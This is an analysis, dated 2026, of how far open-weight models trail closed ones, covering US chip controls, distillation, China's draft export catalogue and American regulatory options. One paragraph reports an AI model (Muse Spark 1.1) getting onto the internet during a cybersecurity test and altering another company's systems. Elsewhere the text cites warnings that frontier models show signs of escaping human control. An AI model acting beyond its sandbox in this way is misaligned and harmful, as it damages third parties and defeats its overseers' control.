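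The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings. It covers chips already installed if the operator later uses them to serve Chinese customers. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

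The rule threatens a large share of China's computing supply. Before the rule came out, the Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that China's computing through foreign clouds would equal 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million chips this year. Huawei's newest flagship has half the performance of an H100, and its older 910C has about three quarters, so China rents about as much computing abroad as Huawei adds in a year.

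Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, making a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. Huawei's manufacturer can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's because export controls keep the necessary machines out of China, and Chinese replacements probably won't arrive before 2030.

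Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what this means on the ground. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. (At the 1.5 million H100s that Epoch AI's trends page gives for Colossus 2, the share would be 5%.)

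But 81,000 H100s is a lot of computing power for the models that open developers train. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, Horinger could repeat the DeepSeek V4-Pro run in under four days, and a run as large as Grok 4's would take about six months. The real times would be longer, because Huawei's chips are harder to use than Nvidia's and Horinger has other customers. Even so, China's own chips could probably support runs of the present size. The shortage will do more to limit experiments, service to customers and attempts to match the much larger runs that American companies are now preparing.

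Chinese developers have started serving customers on Huawei chips. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. This frees Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek will need them, because Nvidia said on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. The shift isn't evidence that DeepSeek can train its next flagship without Nvidia, since training is harder to move to new chips than running a finished model.

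An analyst told Scientific American that a shortage of chips also makes open release more attractive. The American controls may therefore encourage Chinese labs to keep publishing models while making those models less competitive. Parekh lists leases through intermediaries among the ways around the controls, and ETO notes that big Chinese technology firms were increasingly buying restricted Nvidia chips directly in June.

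### Distillation

A lab short of compute can save some by training on a stronger model's answers. It sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error that led to good answers. The lab can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts.

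American companies say that Chinese labs distill their models on a large scale, in violation of the companies' terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of "industrial-scale distillation attacks" on Claude, according to Lv and Zhang in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. In July the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

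Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3, which limits how much Fable could have contributed (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, which matter a great deal for coding and reasoning, but hardly in the long first stage, when a model learns from trillions of words. It could have used answers from older Claude models for longer.

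In an April essay, Epoch AI guessed that distillation generally reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and acknowledged that the evidence was thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the savings ranged from severalfold on one science test to more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so a single test is a poor guide. Over a broader set of tests, the American research model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its method, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case.

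Getting enough data for distillation doesn't seem to be an obstacle. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distillation is less useful for teaching a model to carry out long tasks, because the model has to practise them itself in environments the lab must build.

Kimi K3's results are also evidence that Chinese labs do more than copy. K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Arena's chief executive told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model trained only to imitate another would rarely beat it. But a single coding leaderboard is a narrow test, and a lab could gain most of its model's ability through distillation and the rest through its own work.

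Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers told The Information that GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models now give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious and put a statistical fingerprint in their text that could reveal that another model had trained on it. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, from three to six, if distillation became impossible.

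That estimate deserves some weight, since the researchers know how their own models are made, but it assumes the crackdown succeeds completely. Chinese labs can still pay for training data, and they can use intermediaries to hide their identity. Early results show no harm. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two months after the crackdown began, and its lag at launch was a month shorter than K3's. But Moonshot had probably gathered much of its data before September, so the flagships of 2027 will be a better test.

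Closed labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI could also protect their best models by keeping them for internal use. Competitors would then be unable to distil those models, and the labs could use them to speed up their own research. In its essay, Epoch AI treats this faster research as an uncertain factor that could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

### Where the lag is heading

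Mozilla calculated that closed models have a 1.74-fold lead in task length, or log₂ 1.74 ≈ 0.799 doublings. It gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, which would shrink the lead. If the two labels were reversed, the lead would grow.

Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months (0.799 doublings × 5.5 months) doesn't show whether closed or open models double every 5.5 months, because it makes sense either way. If closed models do, they were at the open models' present level 4.4 months ago. If open models do, they need 4.4 months to reach the closed models' present level.

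Suppose the labels are reversed and both trends hold for a year:

- Closed models gain 12 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 3.077 doublings.
- Open models gain 12 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 2.182 doublings.
- The closed lead becomes 0.799 + 3.077 − 2.182 = 1.694 doublings.
- At their own pace, open models need 1.694 × 5.5 ≈ 9.3 months to make that up.

Most measures of the lag look backwards, counting the months since closed models passed the open models' level. By that measure, the lag would be 1.694 × 3.9 ≈ 6.6 months. The six-month claim would fail by either measure, though only narrowly by this one.

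With Mozilla's own labels, the doubling time is 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month and catch up in about 11 months. A third possibility comes from scaling01, who puts the doubling time for software tasks at about 4 months. If closed models improve at that pace and open models still double every 3.9 months, the gap barely changes.

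| Doubling time in months (closed, open) | Closed lead a year ago | Closed lead now | Closed lead in a year | Time open models would then need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9, 5.5 | Open ahead by 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.69 | 9.3 months |
| 5.5, 3.9 | 1.69 | 0.80 | Open ahead by 0.10 | None |
| 4.0, 3.9 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 2.8 months |

The second column shows that if closed models had been doubling every 3.9 months and open ones every 5.5, open models would have been slightly ahead in September 2025. Epoch AI estimated at the time that they were about three months behind. So the 9.3-month figure describes what could happen if open developers slowed down from now on, not a continuation of the recent trend. The chip rule and the crackdown on distillation might well cause such a slowdown.

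Measurements at each release mostly show the gap narrowing. On the index that yaroslavvb uses, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months for the leading releases of 2026. On Raschka's index, it halved between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the lag is shortest at release, then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new open model sets off talk of a closing gap every four to six months.

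Epoch AI's average lag, which counts every day and not just release days, grew by about a month between its last two estimates. The latest is four months, counting an open model as caught up once the closed model isn't significantly better. It rises to six months if the open model must score higher. *How far behind are open models* found the gap to be almost twice as large on private tests as on public benchmarks, though faults at the companies hosting open models may exaggerate the private results. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in May, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate for open models was six to seven months, at the low end of that range.

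Linear extrapolations of such data have produced very different forecasts. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but on that day it was 93 days by Raschka's measure. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. Because the result depends so heavily on the choice of index, none of these projections deserves much confidence.

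The time between releases may matter more to the six-month claim than any of these trends. In November, Reuters reported a delay at Z.ai and said Moonshot expected that the interval between its major releases could double. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3. If its next flagship takes 200 days, it will arrive in late May 2027. If no better open model appears before then, the lag on Raschka's index would pass six months in early March and reach 264 days (64 + 200), almost nine months, just before the release.

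Another developer could prevent this by publishing something better than K3.1 Pro first. Amazon's Ergo scores 14 points lower on the same index, but Amazon and Meta can buy the chips that Moonshot can't. If the controls work as the US government intends, keeping published models within six months of the frontier could soon depend on whether American companies choose to publish theirs.

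## What would make China stop the publication of weights?

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax each decide whether to publish a model, but the same government regulates all five. If Beijing decided to stop open release, most leading open-weight developers would stop at once, whatever their commercial reasons to continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could do this, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

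### What Beijing gains from open release

Open models bring China influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries with AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, but with models instead of loans. The paper quotes a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who calls this "using technology to carry rules". Zhang expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them.

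Open release also makes up for some of China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% of America's compute. When a Chinese lab publishes a model, developers around the world improve it at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Webster adds that cheap open models put pressure on American AI companies' high prices, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who want to respond to US chip controls.

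Cheung and Wang also see a security benefit. Ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline on classified data if they hold its weights, and no supplier can cut them off. This gives Beijing a good reason to want Chinese organizations to have the weights, but a weaker reason to want them published, because Alibaba could give its weights to the army or to Huawei's chip engineers privately. If it stopped publication, Beijing would mainly lose foreign influence, foreign developers' work and the pressure on American prices.

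China also couldn't easily keep those benefits from foreigners while still publishing weights at home. Anyone in China with a copy could upload it to a foreign site, so a model published only in China would soon be either public everywhere or available only to approved users.

### The signals before October

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June about restricting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Reuters reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, Z.ai and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed. Cheung and Wang, who cite the Reuters report, add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

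OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks about limiting foreign users' ability to download weights while still letting them use the models as a service. This option would have ended open-weight release for most of the world. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that industry participants warned regulators about tighter controls.

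On 17 July, in the middle of these talks, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

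Chinese legal scholars had already suggested how to restrict the publication of weights. At a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed regulating open-source technology in three tiers. Developers of basic technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would generally stay unpublished, or be opened only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, has called for a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

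Chen's scheme was a scholar's proposal, not government policy. But by late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same logic to a national audience.

### What Announcement No. 48 does

The government took its first formal step on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

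The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted technologies, which they need a licence to export. They can export anything that isn't listed without a licence, but must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The October draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26.

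The additions to the catalogue are only a proposal, on which the public could comment until 15 November. But under a temporary rule in the same announcement, companies have had to register with the ministry since 16 October before exporting any of the listed technologies. The rule covers exports that were already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

A company has to register in these cases:

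- It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign party.
- The ministry specifically tells it to register.

The company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then reports the sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The announcement does not require the company to wait for the ministry's approval before exporting.

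The Manus case helps explain why ownership features so heavily. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and banned the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, credits the case with pushing the new export controls forward. The case also shows that Beijing can quickly block a transfer of AI technology. During the same months, Beijing let Chinese labs publish one large model after another, so it seems to have been more worried about losing companies than about losing weights.

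### Which models the draft would restrict

According to Rong, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. Its capability ranks in the top ten in the world.

The draft would also restrict models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that these rules apply to models of any size.

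The table applies the size and compute tests to recent models. The compute figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Weights | Size test | Compute test | Date of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Met | No estimate | 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Met | No estimate | 4 November 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Met | No estimate | 12 August 2026 |
| Ernie 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Met | No estimate | Closed |
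| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Not met | Not met (9.7 × 10²⁴) | April 2026 |

The compute test probably covers few Chinese models today. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with less than a tenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active weights, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹)). DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

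The size test covers more models, but a developer can avoid it by staying just under the limit, at 1.9 trillion weights for example. The ranking test is much harder to avoid because the developer would have to build a worse model. Rong counts V4-Pro among the top ten, so the draft would have restricted it even though it is below the size limit, if DeepSeek hadn't already published it.

Which models meet the ranking test depends on how officials count. A good Chinese model can miss the top ten if they count every version of Claude and GPT separately, but several Chinese labs could qualify if they count each developer once. A model can also drop out of the top ten within weeks as others overtake it. Still, a published model that stays close to the frontier will usually rank near the top however officials count, so the test targets the same models that the six-month claim depends on.

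The newest models from DeepSeek and Z.ai are harder to classify than Kimi. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is the smallest of its family, so the ranking test is the one most likely to apply. DeepSeek reported that it beat V4-Pro, which suggests that it ranks high, but many closed models have come out since. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 looked much stronger on the old version of one index than on the new one.

GLM-5.3 might also be covered by the draft's restrictions on AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, the skill on which Z.ai had reported a narrow lead over the best American models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) linked the model to the draft in October. The rules for agents could also cover models that pass none of the three tests. Rong reports that the draft would restrict planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps with high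 accuracy, and tool-use technology that can choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. Developers increasingly train these abilities into the models themselves, so officials may find it hard to separate a restricted agent from an ordinary model.

These questions matter little in practice for any model in the table except Ernie 5.0, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Beijing would also gain little by controlling files that people abroad already have.

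### Whether publishing weights is an export

The public-domain exclusion covers a model's weights after they are published, but it may not cover the act of publishing them. Moonshot keeps a new model's weights secret until it uploads them, so the upload looks like a transfer of restricted technology abroad. If uploading weights required an ordinary licence, officials could review every major Chinese release and refuse the ones they disliked.

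In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce listed the open-sourcing of AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences and other easier treatment under the draft export catalogue. In these cases, the spokesperson said, a company could basically export as soon as it had filed. The Chinese business outlet Caixin reads the draft the same way in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), reporting that models already published fall outside the controls and that future open releases can get automatic licences.

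The draft treats the first publication of a restricted model as an export that needs a licence, but the licence should be a formality. This is far milder than the limits on foreign downloads discussed in July, and milder than Chen's middle tier, which would have required a security assessment. The companies may have helped soften the rule. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) reports that the authorities consulted leading firms on earlier drafts. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the published version reflected many of the firms' concerns.

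However, automatic licences still give Beijing more power than it had before. The ministry would learn of each restricted release when the company filed, and it could later replace automatic approval with a real review without creating a new system. China had no such procedure when DeepSeek published R1.

The promise also has gaps. Automatic licences apply only to restricted technology, and companies can't export prohibited technology at all. The prohibited list includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. Officials presumably have specialised hacking systems in mind, but a strong general coding model can also write malicious code once someone has removed its safeguards. If the ministry read the item broadly, it could stop the publication of leading models without changing the rules.

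A narrower doubt is whether all the developers' licences count as open source. DeepSeek's MIT licence should on any reading, but Moonshot requires large hosts to sign an agreement, and Alibaba has its own terms for Qwen3.8-Max. Rong assumes that the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt in the same way as DeepSeek's models. If officials took a stricter view of "open source", Moonshot could lose the easier treatment because of the commercial terms that help it earn money from its models.

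The draft could give some companies a reason to publish weights. The spokesperson said that offering access through an API, app or website would not count as exporting a model, and neither would releasing lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. But a company that installs a restricted closed model on servers abroad would be exporting it. It may get an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control. It would face a full review if it wanted an American host to run the model, but not if it published the model. Alibaba can avoid that review because it has its own cloud. A lab like Moonshot, which depends on other companies' computers to serve many foreign customers, would find publication easier.

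### The first registrations

Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open-source release and overseas licensing. The account said companies could carry on with business as usual (quoted in Stan, 2026). The title of Stan's article, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, slightly overstates what happened, since the companies had registered under the temporary rule and no licensing rule was yet in force. People outside China had also been using DeepSeek's models for years (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

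The speed is still informative, because a government that wanted to discourage open release could have delayed the first filings for months. State media instead publicised two companies that completed the process within a week. But it's unclear from the report whether publishing weights, by itself, requires registration. The report mentions open release and overseas licensing together, and a company that licenses its technology to a foreign customer clearly has to register. The registration form also has fields for the recipient and the expected value of the export, which make sense for a contract but not for a file that anyone can download for free.

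Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Moonshot announced it eight days after the registration duty began. The model is well over the size limit and ranked second on a major index, so it would be restricted under two of the tests. Moonshot still published the weights on the promised date, so any required paperwork did not delay the release.

On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. No final catalogue seems to have followed by early December, three weeks after comments closed, so the registration duty remains in force but the licensing rules have not yet taken effect. The most useful detail in the final text will be whether it keeps the automatic licence for open-source releases, and on what conditions.

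### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts the common prediction that China will turn against open weights because dissidents could use them to escape censorship. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, so the authorities could probably trace an AI-assisted campaign. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Developers also train political limits into the models before release. If discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

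The trained-in limits are the weakest of these reasons, since users can remove them by fine-tuning. Smaller models also run on much cheaper machines. But a dissident with an uncensored model still has to distribute its output, and the state controls distribution. China has also published strong models for almost two years without causing any visible political crisis.

A serious cyber attack on Chinese targets is a more plausible trigger. Webster considers it entirely possible that models' hacking ability will lead China to favour control. The October draft supports his view, because its clearest prohibitions and restrictions concern hacking. The ministry's spokesperson explained them by citing attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and the danger of such technology reaching "non-state actors". That danger applies more to a model that any criminal can download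 and run privately than to one behind an API.

The attack would probably have this effect only if it were traced to a Chinese open model. If the attackers had used Claude, or if nobody could tell what they had used, Beijing could instead conclude that Chinese defenders need strong models of their own. A ban also wouldn't take away the model the attackers already had. Officials might therefore prefer narrower rules, such as security tests before release or limits on what developers train into a model. Moonshot has already removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to evaluate it. Both companies may be trying to show that they can manage the risk without a government ban.

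Parity with American models would weaken one of the main arguments for tolerating open release. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to run such models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. The point about the United States would no longer hold if a Chinese lab took the lead. American companies could then download the best model in the world, study it and improve it with many times the computing power available in China.

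Parity would, however, also make open release more valuable to Beijing. A free model as good as the best from OpenAI or Anthropic would improve China's reputation more, and push American prices down further, than one three months behind. So far officials have let labs keep publishing weights as the gap narrowed, including when Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. But the ranking test suggests that officials want to know in advance if a Chinese model will take a clear lead. If one did, they might ask for a delay of a few months, which would protect the lead and preserve most of the goodwill.

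Fear of losing control of AI has become more prominent in official Chinese statements. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The ministry's spokesperson said in October that AI must always remain under human control. Officials who take this risk seriously have a strong reason to oppose open weights, since nobody can switch off a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

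These statements are weaker evidence about weights than they appear. Webster cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who notes that "control" in Xi's speech means more than preventing an AI system from acting on its own. In export policy, it can mean keeping technology away from the wrong people. The ministry's spokesperson called for human control of AI and offered automatic licences for open-source releases in the same answer, so the ministry evidently saw no contradiction between the two at current capability levels. A serious incident in which an open model escaped its operators' control would be a much stronger test of that view than another essay would.

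A deal with Washington could also end or limit publication, though none has been announced. China might agree to withhold its most capable models in return for access to American chips. Publication of weights is visible to everyone, so that part of the agreement would be easy to check. The new catalogue would give Beijing the legal means to carry out the deal, and the spokesperson said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control.

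Beijing would want a lot in return for stopping publication, because open weights are its answer to the American chip controls. The United States has recently tightened those controls, with a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies that took effect in November. If it reversed the rule as part of a deal, Chinese labs would also lose one of their reasons to publish, since they could serve more customers themselves. China would also have to explain the change to the members of its new AI organisation, after telling them that it would share its technology.

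Beijing could also reduce open release without any of these events and without announcing a ban. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a model falls under the rules, and in the summer officials talked about punishing leaks of AI technology under the National Security Law. A cautious company might delay its best model, or publish a smaller one, rather than risk breaking the rules. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such a decision was political or commercial. Alibaba, for example, had good business reasons to close Qwen4-Max a month after the announcement, but it may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the ministry.

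## Could the United States or Europe stop it?

China's government regulates most of the leading publishers of open weights. The US and the EU regulate most of the others, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, as well as many of the companies that use Chinese models. They can therefore stop their own labs from publishing weights and their own firms from using weights published abroad.

A ban on publishing a model works only if it comes before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the US government had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo in November, outsiders wouldn't have the model. But the best published model would have been just as capable, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out and scored higher than Ergo.

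The power over use works after release, but only on people and companies the government can find. The government can order Amazon to stop selling access to Kimi, or Hugging Face to take down the files, but it can't delete copies on private machines or in foreign data centres. Such an order would affect the largest models most, and a model that runs on one graphics card is much harder to suppress. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte per weight (2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5), which fits on an ordinary external drive. But running it takes specialised servers, and most American owners of such servers are companies with a registered address and a legal department.

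### What American labs may publish

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has restricted the publication of weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence justified neither restricting publication nor permanently ruling out restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks, judge them by what published weights add to existing tools, and prepare to act later if necessary.

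Six months later, on 13 January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on model weights for the first time, but only for the most advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that excluding models with public weights left most open development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each strong open release would have freed more closed models from control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

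Ordinary export law is just as lenient, since it generally doesn't cover technology that anyone can get without restriction. The government has found closed models easier to control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, inside or outside the country, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington can evidently stop an American lab within days, but the directive would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at the launch three days earlier.

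The Trump administration has encouraged open release. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models could become global standards and that the government should support them, while leaving developers to decide whether to release a model openly. The voluntary testing programme it set up in August 2026 does not cover open models, so their developers need do nothing to comply. Companies can submit closed models for government review before release, but the programme's rules disclaim any restriction on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

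MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to this exemption, citing Meta as an example. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the first model but exempting the second just because Meta made a business decision to publish its weights.

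The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is only partly convincing, since the developer of a closed model can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job and close the account. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. Developers could meet this requirement by delaying release a few weeks, and several Chinese labs already wait nine days or more after launching a model to publish its weights.

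Compliance becomes harder if the law also requires developers to withdraw unsafe models. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if models fail high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A government can block an open release but can't reverse it. A month later, facing accusations that he wanted to shield his closed-model business, Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). According to Forkast, he instead proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Forkast objects that expensive compliance would favour established companies, including Anthropic.

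Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and the government could block risky training. An open developer could meet all these demands, because they apply before publication. Amodei also proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which is harder to reconcile with open release. A lab can wait, but once it publishes the weights, every other developer can use the model immediately. Regulators would have to delay the release of the weights as well to make the wait effective.

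State laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer that releases open weights can do all of this, although it will learn of fewer incidents because it can't see how others use the model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

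An earlier California bill, SB 1047, alarmed developers of open models because it required them to be able to shut a model down. The final text applied this requirement only to copies the developer controlled, so an open release could have met it. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse, including misuse of modified versions, which is much harder after releasing the weights. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

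### The free-speech objection

A law that made developers get a licence before publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning rules that require government permission before someone may speak. In the 1990s the government required export licences for posting encryption code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued to publish his own code, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech.

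The comparison with weights is imperfect because programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, which was central to Bernstein's case. Nobody writes weights or can read trillions of them as an explanation of anything. Defenders of publication can reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that a scientist who publishes data is also speaking.

But even if weights are speech, the government can argue that it is regulating what the file does when someone runs it. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted this argument about a program that unlocked DVDs. It upheld an order that barred a magazine from posting the program, even though the judges agreed that code was speech. A model that can carry out cyberattacks is more dangerous than a program that unlocks DVDs.

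A licence's chance of surviving in court would therefore depend heavily on its design. One that applied only to models that fail a specified weapons test, with a quick decision and a right of appeal to a judge, would have a fair chance. A general ban on publishing models above a certain size would be much more vulnerable, because it would cover many harmless ones. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether weights are speech, so a developer fighting a restriction could probably delay it for a long time. Anthropic, however, complied immediately with the export directive it received in June.

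### What Washington could do about Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 shifted attention from American publishers to Chinese ones. Officials were already considering several measures, and the table shows what each could reach.

| Option | What it would reach | What it would miss | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of chips and technology to the developer | Use of weights already published | Z.ai listed; DeepSeek not listed |
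| Financial sanctions | Payments to the developer, including shares of hosting revenue | Companies that run the weights without paying | Threatened |
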